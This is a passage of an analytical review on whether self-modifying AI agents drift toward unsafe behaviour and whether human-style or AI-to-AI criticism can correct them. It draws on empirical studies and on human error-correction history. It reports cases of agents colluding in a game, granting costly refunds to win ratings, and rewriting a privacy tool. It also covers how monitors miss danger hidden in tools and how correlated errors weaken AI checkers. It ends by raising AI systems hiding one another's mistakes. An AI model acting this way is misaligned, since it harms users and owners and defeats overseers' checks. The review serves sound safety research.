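Li also tried to identify which agents were acting on their own. The agents' software normally wakes them at regular intervals of a few hours, so Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. A low result means the agent posted regularly, and a high one suggests that a person was prompting it. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classifies as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li classifies as human-influenced.

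The account that founded Crustafarianism posted at irregular intervals. The timing of the account that posted the first anti-human manifesto fell in the middle range, but such manifestos became about one-seventh as common after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. WinWard was one of four accounts that produced 32% of all comments on the site. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that the four accounts belonged to a coordinated bot farm.

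The timing method is indirect, since an agent might post irregularly for technical reasons. Li is also inconsistent about the shutdown, saying in one place that the human-operated agents returned first and in another that the automatic ones did. But the ownership figures and the security flaw don't depend on this method, and they are enough to show that Moltbook wasn't isolated. We therefore can't learn from its strangest episodes what AI agents do without people. The episodes may show that human involvement is a poor safeguard when the humans want attention or have something to sell. They were also conversations, so they don't test the decay theorem, which is about repeated training.

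Wang and colleagues propose eight remedies but tested none of them. Only one has people judge the agents' output, by reviewing a sample of it. The other seven are a rule-based filter, regular comparison with the original model, a return to an earlier version when drift gets too large, more randomness in the output, occasional outside data, deliberate forgetting and the removal of bad memories. One of these might keep even an isolated system safe, because a system that compared itself with a stored copy of the original model could still count as isolated by their definition if the copy was part of the system.

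### Drift in agents that get outside feedback

A system can drift even when it gets outside feedback. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied four ways an agent can change itself: retraining its model, accumulating memories, making or adopting tools, and rearranging its workflow (the sequence of steps it uses for a task). For three of these, they compared the same system before and after the change, and safety fell in all three.

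| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After | After an automatic fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on coding problems it set itself | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B, after three rounds of coding tasks | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B, after 20 rounds of optimization | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

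The retrained models became less safe even when the problems they generated for themselves contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues tested two of these models every 10 steps during 200 steps of training and found that safety declined gradually. The change in workflow also looked harmless. The new version produced three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most harmful one.

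Memory could cause a much more sudden change. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved steadily until about round 60 and then became much less safe. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Real outside feedback caused this drift, because the rating measured the customer's satisfaction but not the refund's cost to the business. In related tests with prepared histories, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made similar mistakes in more than 60% of cases, but never when they had no memory of past cases.

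The results on tools are less clear evidence of drift. Agents built on eight leading models made tools for harmless tasks and then had a chance to reuse them where security mattered. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. When agents adopted outside software, even the best model refused only 7.28% of projects that contained hidden malicious code. Both results show poor judgment, but Shao and colleagues did not show that earlier versions of the agents did better.

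The fixes in the table were all automatic. The first model was retrained on safety, the second was told to treat its memories as references rather than rules, and the third was told to consider safety when it combined answers. None of these fixes returned the system to its original level of safety. An instruction to check outside software for danger worked better, raising the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%, but that model still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

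In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's behavior can drift just from reading a record of its own past results. They gave models a choice between solving a mathematics problem directly, which deducted 0.2 points, and using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The models gained experience on easy problems, where they rarely needed the tool, and then took a test on hard ones.

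One version of Qwen3-4B had received extra training to use the tool. Before it saw any easy problems, it solved 59.2% of the hard ones and used the tool on 57.3%. After five rounds of experience, it solved 45.2% and used the tool on only 17.2%. The version without the extra training solved fewer hard problems at first (54.8%) but more after the five rounds (50.3%).

Han and colleagues describe this kind of drift as a move toward self-interested behavior, but in this case it didn't serve the agent's interests. On the hard problems, the trained model saved about 0.2 points per problem by using the tool less but lost about 0.7 points through wrong answers. Its experience had led it to a worse strategy. Its weights hadn't changed, so deleting the record of that experience should have restored its original behavior.

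A second experiment used groups of eight agents that could choose to collude over three rounds. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, each colluder lost 20%. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. Han and colleagues had trained some agents not to collude. When collusion needed only four agents to succeed, the best training method lowered the initial collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%, but the rate rose again as the agents saw collusion succeed. When it needed six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same learning process could therefore strengthen or weaken the training's effect, depending on what the environment rewarded.

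A third experiment also found drift in only some of the models. Agents bargained over a number for six rounds, with some assigned to raise it and others to lower it. The base version of Qwen3-4B and two GPT-4.1 models departed from their roles more often as the rounds went on, but a version of Qwen3-4B trained to keep to its role did so at a steady, high rate.

### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

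To show that self-modification causes harm, researchers need to know what the same agent would have done without it. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-modifying agent with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to files such as emails, calendars and medical records. The self-modifying agents could edit their instructions, memory procedures or tools, but their weights stayed fixed.

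The benchmark has 48 sequences of tasks. In the first part of each, the agent does ordinary work and learns from feedback. In the second part, it can no longer change itself, and the researchers test whether something it learned earlier does harm. For example, one agent took a tool that removed private details by default and rewrote it to remove them only on request.

The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, and their twins failed none. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears. The twins had no failures because the researchers had searched for tests that the twin would pass and the self-modifying agent would fail.

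Across all the candidate tests tried during the search, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and the twins failed 833 (24.3%). In 514 cases only the self-modifying agent failed, and in 242 only the twin did. This is a fairer comparison, and the difference is much too large to be a coincidence. It may still exaggerate the effect, because the search kept revising the tests toward failures by self-modifying agents. Self-modification seems to have added a moderate amount of risk to a system that was already failing often.

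Self-modification also improved task completion. On the 720 selected tests, the agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for their twins. An overseer who looked only at task completion would have approved of the changes.

The failure rate on the selected tests was 60.8% for Kimi K2.5, 40.8% for Grok 4.3 and 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna. Kimi K2.5 also judged all three, including itself, and may have had some of the same blind spots as the agent it was judging. Das and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can attribute a failure only to the whole process of self-modification. To attribute it to a particular change, they would need a twin that lacked only that change.

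The researchers also built an automatic monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. In a test on Kimi K2.5, the monitor would have stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%), while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by changes to tools, because an agent's reasoning can look fine when the danger is hidden in the tool it is about to use.

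### Automatic limits on drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to limit drift while a system improves itself. They ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering. In each of up to 20 cycles, the system answered a question, received an assessment and used it to try to improve the answer. Automatic rules could stop the process if the answers changed too much, broke certain constraints or seemed likely to get worse.

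The main safeguard is a drift score that compares each new answer with the starting model's answer. It is a weighted average of four kinds of change, each measured from 0 to 1: meaning (38%), the statistical distribution of answers (29%), format (21%) and vocabulary (12%). The process stops when the score exceeds 0.44. Comparing every version with the first one, rather than the previous one, prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. This resembles the remedy for the slightly careless agents in the theorem on bounded rationality.

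Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and average drift in each area stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. The system broke constraints 170 times on the truthfulness tasks and never in coding or mathematics. More than half of the violations were fabrications. The safeguards worked best where a computer could easily tell whether an answer was right.

It isn't clear how much of this success was due to the safeguards, because Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the system without them. They say only that an unprotected system "would likely" have drifted more. They also give the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, but the count is 173 out of 189 both times, which is 91.5%.

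The drift score also measures change rather than harm. A new answer that inserts the word "not" into a safety instruction may score as almost identical to the old one, while a much better explanation of the same point could score as drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a model that starts with bad values scores well by keeping them.

The safeguards run automatically, but they depend on outside material. The system's assessments used reference answers, and the researchers set the weights and the threshold using examples of drift that people had labeled. Sahoo and colleagues also recommend that people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles, but they warn that human oversight may stop working for highly capable or deceptive systems.

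### Which ingredients reduced drift

| Study | What reduced drift | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Original data from outside the loop | Strong for language models, from a direct comparison; weaker for images |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing, since they tested no remedy | None |
| Shao and colleagues | Safety training and automatic instructions | Direct comparisons, but only partial recovery |
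| Han and colleagues | An environment in which bad behavior failed | Good for collusion in a simple game |
| Das and colleagues | An automatic monitor | A test on one model, which missed 23 of 79 harmful outputs |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Probably a fixed reference copy, together with reference answers and automatic checks | Weak, because there was no run without them |

In these studies, nobody stopped the drift by judging the system's changes, though people did write the instructions, choose the tests and label the examples. This fits the claim that a system needs something from outside itself, but doesn't directly support the claim that it needs human judgment. The studies also can't show that people are unnecessary, because none of them compared a human reviewer with an automatic one. The automatic fixes were often incomplete, and a careful person might have caught some of what they missed.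 For instance, a manager who read the refund agent's notes would probably have noticed its new rule.

The type of outside signal mattered more than whether there was one. Fixed original data helped language models because it covered what the researchers wanted to preserve. Customer ratings made the service agent worse because they covered only part of what its owner wanted. An external check on one goal may not protect another goal, and may even push the system away from that second goal.

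### How far small models can tell us about a superintelligence

Many of these results come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026 and far weaker than a superintelligence would be. The experiments were also short, ranging from three rounds to 200 training steps, while a superintelligence might modify itself many thousands of times.

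These experiments don't clearly show that drift disappears as models become more capable. Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, failed the selected safety tests twice as often as GPT 5.6 Luna. In the tests with prepared memories, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely to learn a bad lesson, despite its strong abilities, and GPT-5 was the least likely. The models differ in training as well as ability, so these comparisons don't show whether drift rises or falls with ability.

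The sampling problem would also apply to a superintelligence, since a finite batch can miss rare behavior however capable the system is. But a superintelligence might notice that ambulance advice was disappearing from its training data and write more examples. The small models could not do this because researchers had fixed the training procedure. The experiments are therefore better evidence about particular training procedures than about a system that can examine and redesign its own training.

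A superintelligence would still have to know which rare behaviors to preserve. This is easy for ambulance advice, whose purpose is obvious, but harder for a value that its builders held and never wrote down. Greater intelligence might help the system infer such values from what it already knows, but wouldn't let it recover information it never had. A superintelligence could also learn harmful rules faster. The refund agent adopted one after a single good rating, and a more capable agent with the same incentive might have found more effective ways to please customers at the owner's expense.

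## How human groups correct errors, and how often they fail to

By working in groups, fallible people have eradicated smallpox and worked out the age of the Earth. They catch one another's mistakes, but that doesn't explain why anyone would bother to, or why the person who made the mistake would listen.

### Criticism and power

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that human judgment deserves trust only because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thought experience alone was not enough because people need discussion to work out what the facts mean. A farmer whose crop fails after a dry spring and a change of seed still has to work out which one caused the failure. Mill also saw that discussion can fail when everyone in it agrees. He wrote that people who distrust their own judgment often rely on "the world", but by this they mean their own party,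 church or class. Someone born elsewhere, he argued, would trust a different group just as firmly.

Popper (1960), in *On Sources of Knowledge and Ignorance*, replaced the search for a source of knowledge that never errs with the question of how people can find and remove errors. He answered that they can do so by criticizing other people's theories and, if they can train themselves to, their own. He considered self-criticism highly desirable but not indispensable, since other people may provide the criticism. On this view, a stubborn scientist does limited harm as long as rivals are free to attack the scientist's theory.

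Popper also warned against trusting agreement for its own sake. The philosopher David Hume had written that we believe Caesar died on the Ides of March because historians unanimously say so. Popper replied that they might all be relying on the same false source. Where possible, he preferred to check the fact itself. If you doubt a newspaper report that the prime minister is returning to London early, it is better to call a friend in the prime minister's office than to ask how the newspaper got the story.

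He similarly replaced the political question of who should rule with that of how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage. According to the IEA (2015), a British free-market think tank, he saw democracy as a way to avoid tyranny and allow change without bloodshed. FEE, an American free-market foundation, says he also saw it as a way for politicians to learn that they have made mistakes. An election is a crude way to teach them, because voters can dismiss a government without agreeing on which of its policies failed.

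Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, explained why scientists behave honestly without assuming that they are unusually honest people. One norm he described, organized skepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgment and test beliefs against evidence and logic. He believed that fraud was virtually absent from science because experts rigorously policed one another. Scientists can check their rivals' results, whereas patients usually can't judge their doctor's treatment. Scientists also have a reason to check, because they compete for credit.

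Merton was too optimistic about fraud. In 2012 Ferric Fang and colleagues examined 2,047 retracted articles in biomedicine and the life sciences, and attributed about two-thirds of the retractions to misconduct. Somebody caught these cases, so the policing sometimes works, but nobody knows how many others went undetected.

Policing by fellow experts has another weakness, which is that experts often share assumptions. Longino (1996), in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, starts from the point that data alone never settle which theory is true. A correlation, for instance, supports a claim about causes only when combined with background assumptions, and a group may not notice an assumption that all its members hold. She therefore sets four conditions for criticism that can turn individual opinions into knowledge:

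- publicly recognized forums for criticizing evidence, methods and reasoning
- uptake, which means that the community's beliefs change over time in response to criticism
- publicly recognized standards for judging theories and deciding which criticisms are relevant, with the standards themselves open to criticism
- equality of intellectual authority, so that agreement doesn't result from political or economic power or from excluding dissenters

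The last condition means that the community can't arbitrarily exclude a relevant point of view, though it doesn't give everyone an equal say on every subject regardless of training.

Longino's conditions impose duties on a community, but powerful people may ignore them. Madison, in *Federalist No. 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, relied on self-interest instead. He wrote that people would need no government if they were angels. Since they are not, the Constitution should give the members of each branch the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He added that judges who depended on the legislature for their pay would be independent in name only. His system makes it harder for one branch to take over the rest. It is worse at making their decisions correct, because rival branches can block a good law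 as easily as a bad one, and sometimes they all want the same bad law.

### When a majority is better than one judge

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how much accuracy a group can gain just by voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, he assumed that the group chooses between two options by majority vote, that each member is right more than half the time, and that members' errors are independent.

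If each of three judges is right with probability p, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right 92% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. Voting therefore improves on a single judge only when each judge is right more than half the time. If the judges always err together, the majority is right as often as one judge.

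Most real groups fall between full independence and none. Suppose the evidence in a court points the right way in 90% of cases, and each judge is right in 75% of those. In the other 10%, perhaps because a witness has lied convincingly, each judge is right 25% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall. A panel of three is right 77.5% of the time, slightly less often than if the judges were fully independent. But no panel, however large, can be right more than 90% of the time, because a very large panel would get almost every misleading case wrong.

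Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) proved a more general theorem with the same lesson, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. In a later chapter, *Jury Theorems*, they argue that independence and competence are in tension. In the court example, the judges are competent on average over all cases, but their errors are not independent, because the misleading cases make them err together. Among the misleading cases alone, their errors are independent, but they are no longer competent.

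The theorem also assumes that one of the options is objectively correct. This assumption is reasonable for questions like whether a defendant fired a gun, but less so for questions like how severely to punish the crime. Voting is therefore easier to defend as a way to improve the reliability of factual judgments than of value judgments.

### How well science corrects itself

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, one too large to explain easily by chance. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on average about half as large as the original ones.

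Newer projects have found similar problems in other fields. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found similar replication rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. *Neuroscience findings often can't be replicated* (MacKenzie, 2026) reports that later research failed to replicate several foundational findings in brain imaging.

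A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. A replication large enough to detect a real effect four times out of five will still miss it one time in five. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalyzed the 274 effects retested in SCORE, the project behind the newer social science results. At the usual sample sizes, one original study and one replication often aren't enough to settle whether an effect is real. Combining each original result with its replication gave evidence of an effect in between 59.2% and 81.3% of the pairs, depending on the method. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's effect size than to the original's. Some of the failed replications may therefore have tested effects that were real but smaller than first reported.

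Even repeating a calculation can be difficult. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how 67 teams rechecked 64 articles published in a leading psychology journal in 2024 or 2025. The teams used the original data instead of running the studies again. When they started from the authors' final dataset, they fully reproduced the results in 58.2% of cases. When they started from the raw data, they did so in only 28.4%, and in 37.3% they could not reproduce the results at all. The main difficulty was working out how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude. The results weren't necessarily wrong, but other scientists can't properly criticize steps they can't see.

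These projects correct errors, but slowly. The social science project took seven years, according to *Reproducibility isn't everything* (Hochstrasser, 2026). Finding an error also does little good if nobody responds. Paul von Hippel (2022) studied 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers had tried to replicate by 2015. A failed replication reduced an article's later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. In Longino's terms, psychology had a public forum for criticism but very little uptake.

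Science can also correct itself quickly. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to have traveled faster than light. By the following February they had found faults in their timing equipment, including a loose fiber-optic cable, and other teams soon measured neutrinos traveling at the expected speed. The claim contradicted one of the best-tested theories in physics, so many people had a reason to look for the mistake. A less surprising false finding may not get that attention. John Ioannidis argued in 2012 that science does not correct itself automatically, because errors can last a long time in a field where researchers are rewarded for new discoveries and rarely repeat old studies.

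The overall rate of correction is hard to estimate from any of this, because researchers can't count the errors that everybody still believes.

### When a group agrees too soon

More communication doesn't always help a group find the truth. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in 2007 with a computer model of scientists choosing between two methods, such as an old drug with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. Groups in which everyone shared with everyone settled on an answer faster than groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbors, but they were wrong more often.

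The risk arises because a group learns nothing more about a drug once everyone has stopped using it. Suppose the old drug cures 50% of patients and the new one 55%, and ten doctors each try the new drug on ten patients. If the doctors work separately, and each gives up on the new drug when it cures fewer than five patients, each has a 26% chance of abandoning the better drug. The chance that all ten abandon it is less than two in a million. If they pool their results, and all give up when fewer than 50 of the 100 patients recover, the chance that all ten abandon it is about 13%. Pooling halves each doctor's risk of abandoning the better drug, but makes it far more likely that nobody will keep using it and discover the mistake.

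Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers, which Zollman used as an example in 2010. In 1954 the doctor Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for their work. Zollman found that stubborn scientists can also keep a group from giving up on an idea too early, which supports Popper's tolerance of them. But a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may take too long to learn anything.

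This objection to open discussion applies only in a narrow range of cases. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that less communication helps only when the group is small, its experiments are small and the two methods are almost equally good. Even then, the doctors who gave up on the better drug eventually need to hear from those who kept using it.

### People cut off from correction

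The French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months alone in a cave in 1962 without a clock or calendar. When his colleagues told him on September 14 that the experiment was over, he thought it was August 20. He was sane and was trying to keep track of the date, but his belief about it drifted as small errors added up. The errors went uncorrected because he had nothing to check his count against, and a clock would have been enough.

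Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, went on fighting the Second World War on the Philippine island of Lubang until 1974. Search parties left leaflets and newspapers saying that the war was over, but he dismissed them as enemy tricks. He had at least one companion for most of those years, but his companions shared his training and suspicions, so their agreement gave him confidence without new evidence. He surrendered only after his former commander came to the island and released him from his orders.

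A mind can also do excellent work with little outside contact. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years working mostly in secret on his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Most of the proof was sound, so years of near-isolation had not made him unreliable in general, but he had missed a serious gap that a referee's questions helped expose in 1993. He repaired it the next year with Richard Taylor's help.

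Rulers can be badly informed even when many people report to them. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials were afraid to report poor harvests and competed to report enormous ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tons for 1958, but later revised the figure to about 200 million tons. The state used the inflated figures to decide how much grain to take from villages, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Accurate reports alone might not have prevented the famine. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao Zedong removed him from office, and other officials learned not to repeat the criticism.

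People withhold bad news in less frightening places too. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they recorded more. She thought nurses with approachable managers were more willing to report mistakes. If so, a low number of reported errors may mean that a team makes few mistakes or that its members are afraid to report them.

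These cases are much weaker evidence than the replication projects, because isolation harms people through loneliness, fear and boredom, which have nothing to do with lost criticism. In experiments at McGill University in the 1950s, healthy students lay in a quiet room with their vision and touch restricted, and within days many began to see things that weren't there. The students were deprived of normal sensation rather than of critics. Solitary confinement takes away exercise, daylight and company as well as disagreement, so the mental illness of some prisoners can't show the effect of losing disagreement alone.

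The political cases may be unrepresentative. Historians study Mao's famine because it was a catastrophe, and they have less reason to study rulers who heard little criticism and made no terrible mistakes. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. But these countries differ from dictatorships in many other ways, and elections may prevent famines by pushing governments to act on dangers they already know about. Luis Martínez (2022) used satellite images of night-time lights to check countries' economic figures, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. This is more systematic evidence of false reporting, but a ruler who publishes false figures may know the real ones.

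### Five conditions for correction

The successes and failures of human groups suggest that whether people correct each other's errors depends on five conditions. Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes ten times the safe dose of morphine, and a nurse is the only person in a position to notice.

1. Their errors must be at least partly independent. If they both learned the dose from the same misprinted chart, the nurse will think the prescription is normal.
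2. The nurse must be able to recognize the error, which takes enough knowledge of morphine and a legible record of the dose.
3. The nurse must have a motive to report it. Concern for the patient may be enough, unless the last nurse who questioned this doctor lost their job.
4. Someone must have the power to fix it. The nurse must be able to withhold the drug or quickly reach a person who can.
5. They must share a standard of what counts as an error. If the patient is dying, the doctor may be trying to relieve pain while the nurse is trying to prolong life, and they could disagree about a much smaller dose without either having miscalculated.

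Improving one condition can make another worse. If doctors and nurses train together, they may recognize more errors but also share more misconceptions. If any nurse can stop any prescription, the hospital will prevent some overdoses and delay some correct treatments. The third condition applies only when the check is a person or something else with interests of its own. It would not have applied to a clock in Siffre's cave, which could have shown him the right time without a motive.

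## Whether social correction carries over to AI systems

Several writers want AI systems to correct one another much as scientists, courts and rival politicians do. Most of them also give people a role, but few want people to check every decision.

### Proposals for a society of AI systems

The science fiction author David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, thinks markets, democracy, science, courts and sports cancel out errors through regulated competition. He wants AI systems diverse enough to hold each other accountable in the same way and to stop any one of them from taking over. People would take part "to whatever extent we are capable." Accountability requires knowing which agent did what. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin therefore called for a unique digital license for every agent, along with "white hat" AIs to fight the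 bad ones. He acknowledges that an AI could easily divide itself into separate units but might struggle to keep them separate enough to compete sincerely.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence has always been social, and that its next great increase will come from mixed groups of people and AI agents rather than from a single mind. They compare today's training by human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose instead institutions with fixed roles, like a courtroom that functions whoever the judge is. A labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for bias, while the courts' AI checks risk assessments made by the executive branch's AI. They cite the US founders' principle that power must check power, and want people to remain in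 the loop.

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) rely on penalties in *Institutional AI*. A public document lists what agents may not do, and a monitor compares it with logs of their actions and messages. When the monitor finds a violation, a controller moves the agent to a more restricted status. In one version, an agent goes from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can work its way back by behaving well. The aim is to make breaking the rules unprofitable whatever the agent wants. If a violation would gain an agent 10 points and the monitor catches every violation, a fine of 15 is enough to deter it. If the monitor catches only half, the expected fine drops to 7.5, and the fine would have to exceed 20 to deter the agent. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems need formal penalties more than people do, because people also follow rules out of conscience and concern for their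 reputation.

Penalties can discourage an agent from knowingly breaking a rule, but they do much less to prevent honest mistakes, which neither the agent nor the monitor may notice.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a system closer to the way science handles mistakes. AI agents can write research papers faster than anyone can review them, so their operators would have to earn the right to submit work by reviewing other people's. Reviewers would use different model families where possible and record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Publication would be provisional. Replications and successful challenges would earn rewards, and corrections would link to later work that relied on the faulty result. Such a record would have been useful in psychology, where failed replications have barely reduced citations of the original findings.

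Törnberg runs a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, that follows some of these rules, but he offers it as an illustration and gives no results. He also warns that rules developed for people may not work for agents, which their owners can copy or replace at will.

None of these arrangements has yet been tried on a system far more capable than its critics. Of the five conditions under which people correct one another's errors, AI systems meet some more easily than people do and others much less easily.

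### Different models, similar mistakes

Human critics have had different teachers, jobs and lives, whereas copies of an AI model have all had the same training. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) warns that many copies with the same weights could fail together. The obvious remedy is to use models from different companies.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how different language models are by comparing 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of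 more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared companies and designs.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, but probably not most of it. When the key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong together. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that models' errors were about as correlated on simple statements with almost no labeling mistakes (0.28) as on the study's noisiest set of questions (0.24).

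For a panel of judges, correlation has a simple cost. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to say whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

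All nine judges gave the same answer in 319 cases and were wrong in 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, their errors became more alike.

Groups of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar tasks. The comparison favors people because a human majority defined the correct answers. But on another task, where the correct answers were fixed in advance, nine AI judges were still worth only two votes.

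A panel can nevertheless be better than any of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that labeled products for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any single judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families helped somewhat.

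Gorbett and colleagues show why it may not help much. Suppose a system accepts a fraction *p* of false claims, its checker accepts a fraction *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*. The fraction that both accept, and that the check therefore misses, is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If an AI system and its checker each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Switching to a checker with the same error rate but a correlation of 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the checker's error rate reduces it to 6.3%.

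Tests on 15 openly available models used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them. An organization that chooses a checker only because another company made it may therefore get very little protection against shared errors.

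These tests used short questions and current and older models, so the results might not hold for a superintelligence. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economic analysis of markets for expert services, assumes that as AI improves, mistakes unique to one model will disappear faster than shared ones. Suppose that 1% of questions mislead every model, and that each model also gets 9% of the remaining questions wrong independently. A second model then catches about 82% of the first one's errors. If progress reduces both figures to 0.5%, the second model catches only about half, but the pair is more reliable than before because the errors that get past both models fall from 1.8% of questions to 0.5%.

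### Critics who can't follow the argument

The referee who questioned Andrew Wiles's proof was also an expert mathematician. A superintelligence would by definition have no human equals, so human critics might be unable to recognize its mistakes.

A weaker critic might object to answers that are right. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions with 99% accuracy and a critic with 90% accuracy, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 10.8% of questions, and the system is right in about eleven of every twelve disagreements. A community that always sided with the critic would be right only 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used models to grade one another. The graders underrated models that were more accurate than themselves, because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever their own answers were mistaken. An objection from a weaker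 critic can still be a good reason to run an experiment or recheck a proof, but it isn't enough to show that the system is wrong.

People may find an AI's mistakes particularly hard to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives two reasons. AI systems don't think as people do, so they make "alien mistakes" that a reviewer used to human work may not look for. And training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, whether or not it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents also produce output faster than people can meaningfully review it.

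Evans and colleagues conclude that AI has to audit AI. They think it would be futile for the US financial regulator to send business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate trading platforms that collude with the help of AI. This is a good argument for capable critics, but it conflicts with the need for independent ones. Other systems of similar ability would be best able to follow a superintelligence, but Kim and colleagues found that the most capable models shared the most mistakes.

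### Whether AI systems would collude

A nurse may keep quiet about a doctor's mistake for fear of losing their job. An AI critic has no job to lose, and its developers can train it to look for errors. But a group of AI systems might benefit from hiding one another's mistakes.

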